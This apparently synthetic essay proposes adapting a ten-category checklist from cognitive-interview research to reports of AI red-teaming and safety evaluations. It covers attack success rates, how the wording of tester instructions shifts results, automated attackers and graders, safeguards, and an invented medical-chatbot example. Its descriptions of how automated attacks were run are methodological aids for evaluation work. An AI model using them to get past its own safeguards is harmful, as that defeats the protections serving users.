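# A cognitive-interview reporting checklist as a model for reporting AI red-teaming and safety evaluations

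## Cognitive interviews, AI red-teaming and why their reports are hard to check

Cognitive interviewing tests survey questions before a survey goes out, and AI red-teaming tests AI systems by trying to make them misbehave. Outside readers often cannot tell from reports on either kind of work what the testers did. *The Cognitive Interviewing Reporting Framework (CIRF)* (Boeije and Willis, 2013) lists ten categories of information that a report on cognitive interviews should contain. Whether this checklist could also serve AI testing depends first on how much the two methods have in common.

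### Testing a survey question

In a cognitive interview, a person answers draft survey questions and explains how they understood and answered them, so that researchers can find the faulty ones. Psychologists and survey methodologists developed the method in the 1980s. Willis (1999), in *Cognitive Interviewing*, a manual for a short course, gives the example of a draft question that asks people how many times they have "talked to a doctor" in the last 12 months. The subject thinks aloud, saying whatever comes to mind while working out an answer, and the interviewer stays almost silent. The subject counts a yearly check-up and, probably, visits to specialists about a bad knee and a cough if they fell within the year, but supposes that conversations with a neighbour who is a doctor do not count. The subject has also taken children to a paediatrician and seen a chiropractor, and in the end cannot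 give a number without knowing what the question is meant to cover. Willis remarks that a year may be too long to remember, if other subjects also struggle. The bigger fault is that the question does not specify whose health the talk has to concern or who counts as a doctor.

Many people find thinking aloud difficult, and interviewers have come to rely more on probing, which means asking a follow-up question about the answer just given. Another of Willis's draft questions asked how much of a typical working day people spent on strenuous activities such as lifting, pushing or pulling, and offered a card with answers from "none" to more than four hours. Interviewers then asked what sort of work the person did and how they had arrived at the figure. Those who had said one to four hours were often office workers who lifted almost nothing. They had understood the question but avoided answering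 "none" because it made them look inactive. The testers split the question in two, asking first whether the job required repeated strenuous activity and, only if it did, for how long. A field experiment by Willis and a colleague later supported the new wording. This is the only one of the manual's seven worked examples with such a check; the other changes rest on what the testers saw and on talks with the survey's sponsor.

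Willis sorts faults by the stage at which answering goes wrong: understanding the question, recalling the facts, deciding what to tell, or fitting the answer to the categories. QRCA Views (2026), a magazine for qualitative researchers, still presents nearly the same four stages. Each round of testing uses 5 to 10 subjects. The interviewers write up each interview, meet to discuss changes and revise the questionnaire, often before another round. Willis writes only of looking for clues to what subjects are thinking. In the University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, Hibben and de Jong warn that laboratory subjects probably think harder about the questions than ordinary respondents will. They add that so few subjects cannot uncover every problem.

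### Testing an AI model

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make an AI system fail or behave harmfully in order to find its flaws. The term comes from military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy, and reached AI through cybersecurity. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) describes a typical exercise in which testers learn what an AI model is not supposed to do, then try one prompt after another to make the model do it.

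In one harmless example, Microsoft's red team tested whether an image generator associated certain jobs with a gender by asking for a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room, with the secretary standing and the boss sitting. The testers left both genders unspecified, then checked which ones the model had drawn. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reproduces four of the pictures and classifies the weakness as model bias.

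"Safety evaluation" is a broader term for any structured test of an AI model's capabilities or tendencies that are relevant to harm. It includes both red-teaming and benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. Microsoft assigns these to different teams. Its red team adapts its probing to each product and looks for kinds of harm that the benchmarks do not yet cover, while other teams run the safety benchmarks.

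If the results are published, they usually appear in a model report, which many developers call a "system card" or "model card". In it, the developer (the company that built the model) describes the model and its safety tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives two reasons for publishing a model report: it provides evidence for the developer's safety claims, and it lets other people examine the methods behind them.

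### How far the likeness goes

The resemblance is easiest to see when the red-teamers are people. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans regard as second-rate. Each had 45 minutes to get a commercial chatbot to make prejudiced remarks about such universities. They made 82 attempts, averaging 6.7 exchanges each. Most early prompts failed, but the testers improved quickly after a first success, often by reusing successful wording in a new scenario. One tester had the chatbot play a friend giving advice before a blind date, then a senior manager about to receive a new employee, and told the researchers, "I got the hang of it as I went along." For every attempt, the testers recorded a harmfulness rating, the kind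 of stereotype, the reason for their judgement and the full conversation. They judged 52 attempts successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

Much of this would look familiar to a cognitive interviewer. A small number of people with relevant knowledge probe something a limited number of times, adjusting as they go, and somebody then sorts what they saw into types of problem. Willis defends improvised probes by arguing that the most productive ones tend to arise during the interview and could not have been planned. That also describes the blind date. The comparison does not come from either literature, however, and it is weaker for the last step, repair. Survey testers rewrite the question and try it again, but Kim's testers were working on other companies' products and could not change them. Even when the developer runs the exercise, it can be unclear how findings lead to repairs. *Red-Teaming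 for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of the practice, warns that red-teaming could become a mere stamp of approval if companies announce that they have done it without disclosing which problems they found or fixed.

Cognitive interviews and red-teaming also differ in what they test. A cognitive interview tests the question, with the respondent helping to find its faults, whereas red-teaming tests the model that answers. An interviewer therefore needs respondents to explain how they reached their answers, while a red-teamer can often judge the output alone, since working instructions for making a poison are a failure however the model arrived at them.

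AI red-teaming can also be done on a much larger scale than cognitive interviewing. Willis advises interviewers to do no more than three interviews a day. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a program carry out 22,500 attacks on five models. That produced too many answers for people to read, so another AI model graded them on a ten-point scale. Willis's interviewers used no such grader. When a red-team does use one, readers of its report also need to know how accurate the grader is.

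The largest difference may be in how much depends on the result. When subjects could not sensibly explain why they had never tested their homes for radon, the sponsor of Willis's survey agreed to drop the question. A safety evaluation can affect whether a company releases a model at all. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, that developers cite such results to support important claims about a model's risk, and that OpenAI has committed to publishing its reasons for a release along with its test results. A developer that lets people download its model often cannot reverse that decision.

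Survey testers can also work for the organisation whose questions they test, so independence does not explain this difference. Willis developed his examples in the laboratory of the US National Center for Health Statistics, mainly for the centre's own household health survey. But the centre presumably had little to gain from letting a bad question through, whereas an AI developer has a product to release. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies writing their model reports on "aggressive commercial schedules".

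### What readers of the reports cannot see

In a 2007 review of cognitive interviewing, Beatty and Willis observed that it can be hard to know what people mean when they say they have conducted cognitive interviews. Boeije and Willis made the same complaint in 2013 as background to their checklist. They wrote that researchers everywhere had adopted the method but carried it out in very different ways, and that their publications did not make clear how they had done it.

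CSET makes the corresponding point about AI, that the definition of red-teaming is "fuzzier" there than in cybersecurity. People use the word interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and other effort to draw out whatever a model can do. If a company says only that it red-teamed its model, it might therefore mean that testers attacked the model's safeguards or that they measured its abilities. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make a different complaint in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking about a whole plan or system and has narrowed to a search for flaws in single models.

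Feffer and colleagues tried to measure how much one detail that a report might leave out, the instructions given to testers, affects the results. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red-teamers and had a model rewrite them to name three kinds of harm at three levels of precision. That gave 45 versions, each of which produced 100 attacks on every target model. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. These two comparisons are weak evidence because the examples and definitions were already in the five original texts, and something else about those texts may explain the gaps. The evidence is firmer for the kind of harm, which the researchers varied themselves. Naming a different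 harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for switching to a different target model. No human testers took part, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

Willis tells cognitive interviewers not to ask whether the subject thought a question was "just about physicians", because that suggests an answer, and to list all the reasonable interpretations instead. A reader who cannot see the probe cannot tell whether it led the subject. Readers of red-team reports often have the same problem. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some publications gave the full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

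Feffer and colleagues conclude that results reported without the testers' instructions are "uninterpretable". That seems about right for a success rate or a comparison between two models. It is too strong for a single failure reported with the full conversation, because the conversation shows that the weakness exists whatever the tester's instructions were.

The remedy in both fields is an auditable report, which lets a reader trace each conclusion back to what the testers did and observed, and see what is missing. This working definition draws partly on Hibben and de Jong, who want researchers to keep recordings of cognitive interviews as part of an "audit trail" that connects every finding to its source. It also draws on *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which reports that readers of AI results cannot yet reliably compare results across sources, identify what a report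 omits, or trace a broad claim to its evidence.

A report can meet that definition and still describe a poor test. Suppose a team gives three testers an hour each, with vague instructions, finds nothing, and publishes every word of the instructions and conversations. Its reporting quality, meaning how fully the report describes the test, is excellent, so any reader can see that the test is weak. If a developer instead sums up a careful month-long exercise in one sentence, the test may have been very good, but nobody outside can know. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the underlying evaluations. Even a full description may not be enough for a reader to judge the test. When three research groups tried out the survey checklist, Willis and Boeije (2013), in *Reflections on the Cognitive Interviewing Reporting Framework*, found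 that the groups described their steps more completely but tended not to justify them.

No published work appears to have applied the ten-category checklist to AI testing. Reuel and colleagues compare their own format with 15 earlier tools for documenting models, data and tests, and the checklist is not among them. McCaslin and colleagues looked for precedents in medicine's CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials, the social sciences' practice of registering a study plan in advance, and machine learning's reproducibility checklists. Those precedents fit best when researchers set the procedure beforehand, as with a benchmark, and the first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, not red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues do offer thirteen headings for describing a red-team exercise, including the testers' expertise, the time allowed and the definition of harm, but these mostly concern how the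 organisers set up the exercise. The ten-category checklist also covers the analysis and findings, and it is designed for testers who change course mid-session.

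## The ten categories, and what each would ask of a red-team report

The checklist's ten categories contain 31 questions, which Boeije and Willis based on several existing checklists for qualitative research. Researchers still use the categories. *Questionnaire Translation, Adaptation, and Co‐Creation of the Swedish Version* (2025), which concerns a questionnaire on children's fear of pain, structures its interview report around them.

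The second column below condenses the questions in the *Cognitive Interviewing Reporting Framework (CIRF)*. The questions come from a copy that a later research team filled in with the page and line of each answer. The other two columns are a proposal.

| Category (number of questions) | Questions in brief | Red-team counterpart | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research objectives (3) | Aims; what led to the pretest; theoretical perspective | Which harm, who might cause it and how (the threat model); which decision depends on the test | A threat model is only a rough match for a theoretical perspective |
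| 2. Research design (1) | Basis for each feature of the design | Reasons for the choice of harms, testers, hours, tools and access | None |
| 3. Ethics (4) | Committee approval and consent; how researchers introduced the project; why people took part; confidentiality | Testers' pay and exposure to disturbing material; permission to attack the model; handling of dangerous output | The model replaces the respondent, so consent and motivation concern the testers instead |
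| 4. Participant selection (2) | Respondents' details; whether the selection suited the aims | Testers' skills and languages; models and topics chosen | One selection becomes two, of people and of models |
| 5. Data collection (7) | Interviewers; their training; recordings; notes; think-aloud or probing; changes of protocol; saturation | Testers; their instructions; logs; manual or automated attacks; changes of method; reason for stopping | No question about model version, safeguards or elicitation |
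| 6. Data analysis (6) | How raw data became problem categories and solutions; software; repeat analysis; teamwork; other kinds of observation; use of numbers | Rule for counting an answer as a failure; who or what graded it; disagreements; discarded attempts | No question about the accuracy of an automated grader |
| 7. Findings (2) | What happened with each survey question; differences between kinds of respondent | Attempts and failures for each harm, and by language, tester or model | A questionnaire has a fixed number of questions, but possible attacks have no limit |
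| 8. Conclusions, implications, and discussion (2) | Revised questions; relation to earlier evidence | Repairs and retests; comparison with earlier models | Outside testers usually cannot make repairs |
| 9. Strengths and limitations (3) | Prior expectations or experience; how far findings generalise; contribution to method | What the team expected; which result would have changed its mind; which uses it left untested | No requirement that the team wrote its expectations down beforehand |
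| 10. Report format (1) | Main study documents attached for independent inspection | Instructions, conversations, grading rules | Some of these documents could help an attacker |

### From a conversation to a conclusion

Many of the questions can be answered in a few words, such as whether the researchers recorded their sessions. The answers to others determine whether a reader can trace how the team got from what happened in a session to its conclusions about the model.

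A report needs to state the objective precisely, because its wording can change how often attacks succeed. In the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest of their main targets, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5% of the time when they named loss of life, whether or not they also mentioned making the poison ricin. The researchers think the more specific requests triggered the model's refusals. If a team reports only that it tested for "physical harm", readers cannot tell which of these objectives it used.

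The research design category has a single question, about the basis for each feature of the design. It is probably the hardest of the 31 to answer well. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed gave testers between thirty minutes and two weeks, so even the length of a session needs a reason. Their account of their own experiment is a good example. They used a published method in which an attacking model revises a failed prompt and tries again, because simpler methods failed against their targets. They also kept the same attacking model throughout their main experiment, so that differences between results could not come from the attacker.

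A reader can argue with reasons like these, for example by objecting that a stronger attacker would have succeeded more often. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model as the attacker, success rates did rise overall, although the main effects of the instructions reappeared. The original rates are therefore better evidence of the effect of wording than of how safe the five targets were.

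Between rounds, cognitive interviewers may revise both the survey questions and their own protocol. The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets standards for cognitive interviews by federal agencies, allows for both in its *Statistical Policy Directive No. 2 Addendum* (2016). Boeije and Willis therefore ask whether and how the protocol changed during the research.

Red-teamers have at least as much reason to answer. Feffer and colleagues first sent their attack prompts to the targets unrevised, and added a revision step only when that failed. They also switched off the attacking model's reasoning mode because the model refused to write attacks with it on. Without these details, a reader might think the published success rates came from the instructions alone.

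In a red-team exercise, the developer may fix or replace the model while the testers are still working. Under the checklist, researchers should report changes to the interview protocol and include a copy of any revised survey questions. A red-team report would also need the date of each change to the model, so that readers can tell which version each attempt was made on.

The next step is to turn raw data into categories. In the Office of Management and Budget's account, analysts summarise how each respondent reached an answer, compare the summaries across respondents and then across groups, and only then draw conclusions about the survey question. They must document this well enough for an outside researcher to repeat the analysis. A red-team would go from the full conversation to a verdict on that attempt, then to a type of failure, and finally to a claim about the model.

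A verdict can depend on a threshold that the reader never sees. Feffer and colleagues counted an attack as successful if their AI grader scored it at least six out of ten. Raising the threshold to eight could only have lowered the success rates for the same conversations. The researchers also analysed only 20,812 of a planned 22,500 answers, because some of the models' responses failed. To check a success rate, a reader needs to know both the threshold and what happened to the missing 7.5%.

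Boeije and Willis also ask whether more than one researcher repeated all or part of the analysis. Feffer and colleagues did this for one half of their study, which classified the instructions in published exercises. Three of them independently read overlapping sets, and two later made a second pass because definitions of harm had become mixed up with examples and grading criteria. They discussed their disagreements but did not count them, which is normal in qualitative research. A count would be more useful when the finding is itself a number of failures. In the other half of the study, a single AI model graded every attack, which the researchers list as a limitation.

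The checklist has no question about repeating the test, as distinct from repeating the analysis, perhaps because an interviewer can hardly ask the same person the same question twice and get a fresh reaction. But a chatbot may refuse a request once and grant it the next time, so one refusal is weak evidence. McCaslin and colleagues do ask developers how many times they ran each test and how uncertain the results are.

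The checklist's findings category includes how results differed between kinds of respondent. A red-team report needs the same breakdown by kind of harm, as the experiment on instructions shows. Averaged over all harms, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the most general wording, 16.1% with the intermediate wording and 17.3% with the most specific. Psychological harm alone accounts for the rise between the intermediate and most specific wording, with its success rate going from 16.0% to 22.7%. For physical harm and harm to people's autonomy, the success rate kept falling as the wording became more specific, so the average is misleading for two of the three harms.

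Under an earlier draft of the US standards, published for comment as an addendum to *Statistical Policy Directive No. 2*, a report should also explain counterexamples. For a red team, these would include attacks that failed although similar ones succeeded. They help a reader judge whether the testers found a general weakness or one phrase that happened to work.

The strengths and limitations category includes the testers' prior expectations. Testers who expect a model to be weak on one topic will presumably spend more time on it, so readers should know what the testers expected. McCaslin and colleagues go further than Boeije and Willis by asking which results would have counted against the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer had registered them in advance. Advance registration matters because a team that already has its results can choose a standard those results meet.

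A study can fix its plan in advance without registering it. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis health advice* (2026) did not register a protocol but reports fixing its criteria and statistical methods before scoring the answers. Readers have to take this on trust. Its statement of limitations is unusually specific. The study put 61 questions to five public chatbots over five days and detected no overall difference in safety, but it warns that this does not establish equal safety, stable rankings or repeatable performance. All five chatbots produced some unsafe or potentially misleading content.

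The last category is a single request for the main study documents that others would need to inspect the study independently. The researchers who filled in the copy of the checklist marked it "NA", explaining that they had studied how people think and had not set out to develop a questionnaire. That seems a poor reason, since an interview guide would help readers check either kind of study. The same researchers located their answers to all six questions on data analysis within ten lines of their manuscript. A completed checklist shows readers where to look, but the answers may still lack detail.

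A red team's documents would include the testers' instructions, the full conversations, the grading rules and the prompt given to any automated grader. Some of this could help people misuse the model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave dangerous details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. Readers then have to trust the third party, which is worse than checking for themselves but better than having only the developer's assurance. Feffer and colleagues instead cut the ricin example off before the operative steps and offered the full set of attacks only to researchers and the affected developers' safety teams.

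### When a model takes the respondent's place

The ethics category fits worst because its questions about consent, motivation and anonymity assume a human respondent. They are still useful when asked about the testers. Feffer and colleagues found exercises that offered fixed payments, prize money or only the chance to contribute to AI safety. A prize for each successful attack might encourage testers to collect easy failures instead of looking for serious ones, so the motivation question matters for the results as well as for fairness.

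Testers and graders may also need protection. Although a program carried out the attacks, Feffer and colleagues read outputs about murder, abuse and self-harm while reviewing their results. They point out that people who review automated red-teaming are exposed to much the same material as people who do it by hand.

Permission is another ethical question that affects the evidence. The researchers asked several companies whether they could test their closed models, received no answer, and did not attack those models. Their results therefore cover only models with openly available weights and one commercial model family they were authorised to use. A reader who did not know this might think the targets were chosen for scientific reasons.

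Survey testers select participants who are likely to reveal faults, such as people with disabilities when the questions are about disability, so the Office of Management and Budget warns that the findings do not generalise statistically. Likewise, if a third of a red team's attacks succeed, it does not follow that a third of harmful requests from the public would.

The checklist has no question about which version was tested. Survey testers hardly need one, because they can print the exact wording of the survey question. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (2026) notes that the same chatbot name may refer to different underlying models over time. A red-team report therefore has to give the exact version and the dates of testing. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose *Audit Cards*, a format for reporting the context of AI evaluations,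 in which evaluators would also state what would make their results obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model.

Medical researchers have met the same problem. *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) reviewed 137 studies of chatbots that give health advice. Most did not identify the model adequately, and fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the test or the number of prompts. The guideline has 12 items and 39 subitems, including model identifiers, how prompts were developed, and funding. Some researchers now collect this information from the start. For example, *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* (2026), which tested answers to patients' questions about visual field defects, recorded the model identifiers, means of access, dates and prompting strategies.

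A red-team report also has to state which safeguards were on, because a developer may test the product with its filters and trained refusals in place, or a version without some of them. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testing only with safeguards can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody finds a way around them. Testing only without safeguards does not show what an ordinary user could get from the product.

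Elicitation also needs its own entry. If testers find nothing, readers need to know how hard they tried before taking that as evidence that the model is safe. Relevant details include the number of attempts, the time allowed, the tools, and whether testers could adapt their prompts after a refusal. Even the length of the instructions may matter. In the experiment by Feffer and colleagues, attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium ones and 19.2% with long ones. The researchers did not vary length deliberately, so this comparison has the same weakness as those for examples and definitions.

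The remaining addition concerns automated graders. McCaslin and colleagues ask which model did the grading, how the developer modified it, how the process worked, and whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other graders. The comparison matters most because a grader that misses half of the failures will make a model look safer than it is, however many conversations it grades.

### Who did the testing, and for whom

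Boeije and Willis ask who conducted the interviews, how many interviewers there were and what training they had, but not who employed them or what they stood to gain.

*Consolidated criteria for reporting qualitative research (COREQ)*, an older checklist by Tong, Sainsbury and Craig (2007), comes closer. It has 32 items for studies based on interviews or focus groups, and the first eight concern the research team. Besides experience and training, they cover the interviewer's credentials, occupation and gender, any earlier relationship with the participants, and what the participants knew about the interviewer. The eighth asks about characteristics such as the interviewer's bias, assumptions, and reasons for and interests in the topic.

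In a red-team report, an honest answer about occupation would show that a tester worked for the developer. An answer about interests might add that the tester owned shares in the company or was working to a fixed launch date. But Tong and colleagues seem to have had individual researchers in mind. A company could answer the question as worded by writing that its testers care deeply about safety, without disclosing anything about commercial pressure.

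The EQUATOR Network's *The SRQR reporting checklist*, another list for qualitative research, has a separate item for conflicts of interest. Researchers must describe anything that might have influenced the study or its conclusions, how they managed it, and what part funders played in collecting, interpreting and reporting the data. The requirement about funders would transfer well to AI, because it covers a developer that pays for a test and then edits the report. Staufer and colleagues ask for similar disclosures specifically for AI, including how the evaluators were chosen and paid and what access they had.

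These questions would fit best beside the existing ones about interviewers. A red-team report would then disclose who employed the testers, who paid them, and whether the developer could change or block publication. Developers that test their own models would have further items to answer.

### An invented example

Suppose that a company is preparing to release a chatbot that gives medical advice. The company, the chatbot and all the figures below are invented. The company's model report contains this paragraph:

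> Before launch, a team including clinicians extensively red-teamed the chatbot across a range of medical emergencies. The chatbot reliably directed users with urgent symptoms to emergency care. We addressed the few issues the team found.

The ten short entries below show how a report on the same exercise might read. They add the model version, the safeguards, the testers' employer and the check on the AI grader to what Boeije and Willis ask for.

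1. Research objectives: To find out whether the chatbot sends users with emergency symptoms to emergency care. The threat model is an ordinary user who describes the symptoms badly, with no attacker involved. The company will use the result to decide on release.
2. Research design: 120 conversations through the public chat window, 30 each on heart attack, stroke, meningitis and overdose. The company's doctors considered these the most dangerous emergencies to miss. Testers stated the symptoms plainly in half of the conversations and played them down in the other half, because real patients do both.
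3. Ethics: No patients took part and testers used no patient records. Testers received their normal salaries, with no bonus for finding failures. They could stop the overdose conversations at any time.
4. Participant selection: Two nurses and four engineers, all employees of the company, all working in English. They tested version 2.3.1 with every safeguard on.
5. Data collection: After an hour's training, each tester held 20 conversations of up to ten messages on 3 and 4 March. The company saved them all. Neither the instructions nor the chatbot changed during those two days. The last 20 conversations revealed a new kind of failure, so the team did not reach saturation.
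6. Data analysis: A conversation counts as a failure if the chatbot never advises emergency care. An AI grader found 2 failures. Two emergency doctors then read all 120 conversations independently. They disagreed about 6, which a third doctor decided. The final count was 12, including the 2 that the grader had found.
7. Findings: The chatbot failed in 1 of the 60 conversations with plainly stated symptoms and in 11 of the 60 with symptoms played down. It told one user who mentioned confusion and a stiff neck after "a bit of a fever" to rest and drink fluids.
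8. Conclusions: The company changed the chatbot's standing instructions and released it as version 2.3.2. Testers sent the user's messages from the 12 failed conversations to the new version, once each. It gave the right advice in 8 cases and failed in 4, all with symptoms played down.
9. Strengths and limitations: Before the test, the team registered its standard for calling the chatbot reliable, which was no more than 2 failures in either set of 60. It did not test other languages or questions about children. It did not repeat the 108 successful conversations on version 2.3.2.
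10. Report format: The appendix contains the testers' instructions, all 120 conversations, the 12 repeats, the grading rule and the AI grader's prompt.

These entries let a reader reject the conclusion that the chatbot reliably directs users with urgent symptoms to emergency care. The team had allowed at most 2 failures in 60 conversations, and version 2.3.1 failed 11 times when users downplayed their symptoms. The repaired version, 2.3.2, still failed in 4 of those 11 conversations, which already exceeds the limit, and nobody retested the other 49.

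Readers couldn't learn any of this from the original paragraph, although the company could defend most of its wording. Clinicians did take part, four emergencies are arguably a range, and the company did do something about the failures. The entry for data analysis is important because if the company had relied on its AI grader, it would have counted 2 failures and could have declared that the chatbot met the standard. The registered standard matters too, because without it the company could have argued afterwards that 108 correct responses out of 120 were reliable enough.

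The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that version 2.3.1 gave the right advice in 59 of 60 conversations when users stated their symptoms plainly and in English. But the combined result of 12 failures in 120 doesn't estimate how often the chatbot would fail real patients, because the testers chose to have half of their imaginary users play down their symptoms.

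## Did checklists improve reports? The 2013 trial and evidence from medicine

Boeije and Willis proposed their checklist and asked researchers to test whether it was usable. Three groups had already tried it, and their papers appeared in the same 2013 issue of the journal *Methodology*. Nobody seems to have tested it more rigorously since. Most of the evidence on whether checklists change reports comes from medicine.

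### Three groups try it out

One group of researchers used cognitive interviews to investigate a problem with a questionnaire about aging. Its questions on physical decline had performed very well in earlier surveys, but when people with rheumatic diseases responded, their answers to questions meant to measure the same thing were poorly correlated. The interviews revealed some badly worded questions, which the researchers rewrote. However, the wording faults had nothing to do with arthritis and did not correspond to the weak statistics, so the interviews apparently did not explain the inconsistency.

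Researchers at Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office, had already tested a European health survey and written a report in the office's usual format. For *Evaluating the Cognitive Interviewing Reporting Framework (CIRF)* (2013), they rewrote that report to fit the checklist's ten categories. They concluded that wider use of the checklist would make reports more complete and easier to compare between countries. They also called it a "minimal standard" because a report could contain much more than the checklist lists.

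This rewriting is the closest the trial came to a before-and-after comparison, since both versions describe the same interviews. The comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit a little, because most reports improve in a second draft. Rewriting also can't add information that the interviewers never wrote down. Willis and Boeije suggest that future researchers could use the checklist to direct a project from the start, which would largely prevent such gaps.

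The remaining group, Padilla, Benítez and Castillo, reported their study in *Obtaining Validity Evidence by Cognitive Interviewing to Interpret Psychometric Results* (2013). They held 21 interviews about a Spanish-language scale of family functioning and analysed the answers of 28,371 people who had completed it. They wanted to know whether the interviews could help explain the statistics, and they also assessed the checklist as a way of reporting the interviews. Combining a few dozen red-team conversations with thousands of benchmark answers in a model report is a similar task. The checklist gives little help with it, since only one of its 31 questions concerns numerical evidence.

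Willis and Boeije reviewed the three groups' experiences and found that the groups generally considered the checklist usable and that it led them to describe the main steps more completely. The checklist explicitly told them to explain features such as the objectives and the design in full, but all three reports tended only to state what the researchers had done. The groups also disagreed about whether the checklist required the right amount of detail.

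Missing reasons are a serious gap in a checklist meant to show how researchers reached their conclusions. Suppose researchers report that two people read the transcripts, sorted the problems into five types and rewrote eleven questions. A reader would know every step, but not why a particular remark counted as a problem or why only those eleven questions needed new wording.

The wording of the checklist may be partly to blame. Only one of its 31 questions explicitly asks for the basis of a decision, and eight begin as yes-or-no questions. Researchers can answer "yes" to "Was saturation achieved?", for example, without explaining how they decided that further interviews would reveal nothing new.

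The disagreement about detail may be harder to resolve. A researcher could answer the question about how interviewers were trained in a few words or several pages, and either answer would complete the item. If the checklist is only a minimum, as the Dutch researchers thought, two reports can both satisfy it but differ greatly in how much a reader can check.

The trial is weak evidence that the checklist improves reports. It consists of the experiences of three groups, with no comparison group that wrote reports without the checklist, and the two people who summarised it had designed the checklist. It is better evidence for the unfavourable finding about missing reasons, because the designers had no motive to exaggerate that finding.

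### Citing the checklist and showing it

Health researchers still use the checklist, but their papers often mention it in only one sentence. In *Parental understanding of crucial medical jargon used in prenatal prematurity counseling*, Rau, Basir and Flynn (2020) write that the checklist "guided" their report of 16 interviews with parents of premature babies. The Swedish study of children's fear of pain uses similar wording. In *How patients with insomnia interpret and respond to the consensus sleep diary*, Bini, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) write that their study "followed" the checklist. Such a sentence does not show which of the 31 questions the researchers answered, or where in the paper they answered them.

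The reports can still be informative. Rau and colleagues disclose that they recorded the interviews but did not transcribe them word for word. Bini and colleagues, who tested a Swedish translation of a sleep diary on 13 patients, list ten patient suggestions they rejected, with a reason for each.

Those reasons illustrate the problem that Willis and Boeije found. Nine of the ten are the same phrase, that the change to the original would be too significant. That phrase is used to reject both an entirely new question about sugar and a proposal to put the question about alcohol after the one about coffee. Only the request to let patients track their sleep with smartwatches got its own explanation, that the watches vary in reliability and cannot capture how people feel they slept. Translators of an established diary do have to keep it close to the original, so the general policy is sensible,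 but a reader cannot tell why reordering two questions would breach it.

Other researchers publish the completed checklist. The filled-in copy that supplied the wording of the 31 questions comes from *Improving the methods for patient-reported experience measures in palliative care* (Luckett, Virdun and colleagues, 2022). The researchers interviewed 15 seriously ill patients about a 33-item questionnaire on their care, and their article explains their choice of methods. The interviewers asked follow-up questions after each item rather than at the end because they expected illness and medication to affect patients' memory of earlier items. They worked in pairs, a nurse and a social scientist, partly to guard against either one's assumptions. They aimed for 15 participants because they knew of no published guidance on sample size and similar studies had used comparable numbers.

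Luckett and colleagues also report that a single researcher carried out the analysis, though he discussed it regularly with the team. They say they did not check the findings against other kinds of data or return transcripts to the patients. Researchers could easily leave out such facts if no checklist item prompted them. The cognitive-interview checklist does not explain all of these disclosures, however, because the team also completed COREQ, the older checklist for qualitative research, which includes the item on returning transcripts.

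Even so, the methods section has only one sentence about the questionnaire changing partway through the interviews, and it doesn't say after which interview this happened. The completed form also gives page and line numbers from the submitted manuscript, which a note at the end warns may no longer match after copyediting. The note recommends using the section or paragraph instead, but most of those entries read only "Paragraph 2" or "Paragraph 3", with no section named. An editor with the manuscript could check the form in a few minutes, but a reader of the published article would have to search.

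*Refining the Immersive Technology Evaluation Measure for Virtual Reality Clinical Skills* (Alblooshi, Almarzooqi and colleagues, 2026) is a much fuller report. The researchers tested a 40-question English questionnaire about virtual-reality training on ten medical students whose first language was Arabic. The students had trouble with 19 questions. The researchers proposed new wording for 11, changed only the presentation of 2 and left 6 as they were. They published the completed checklist and a supplement that records the problem, the decision and the reason for every question.

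One question was whether the student would need a technical person's support to use the technology. Some students wondered whether this meant the first time or every time. The researchers kept the wording because the original questionnaire did not specify, and adding a time frame might have changed what the question measured. Another team might have chosen differently, but readers can see the decision and the reasons for it.

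The detail also lets readers correct the summary. Alblooshi and colleagues write that problems were most frequent in the questions on immersion (6 of 9) and usability (6 of 10), but a higher proportion of the debriefing questions caused trouble (4 of 5). They point out that the students had never had a formal debriefing, so the wording of those questions may not be at fault. A reader who saw only the percentages could wrongly conclude that the debriefing questions most needed repair.

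A red team could keep the same kind of record, with a verdict and a reason for each attempt, but the ten-category checklist does not require one. Researchers following it need only describe in general terms how they turned raw data into problems and solutions.

These few papers do not show how common either practice is. No published review appears to have measured how fully researchers comply with the checklist. The nearest equivalent is a review that the consultancy Lumanity presented in 2026 and describes in *Toward more transparent reporting and interpretable thresholds for cognitive debriefing*. It examines how studies report the results of interviews that check whether patients understand medical questionnaires, and whether the studies set a numerical threshold for an acceptable level of misunderstanding. Lumanity notes that regulators value such evidence but do not consistently specify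 a threshold. It can therefore be unclear whether a question has failed when a minority of patients misunderstand it.

### CONSORT in four medical journals

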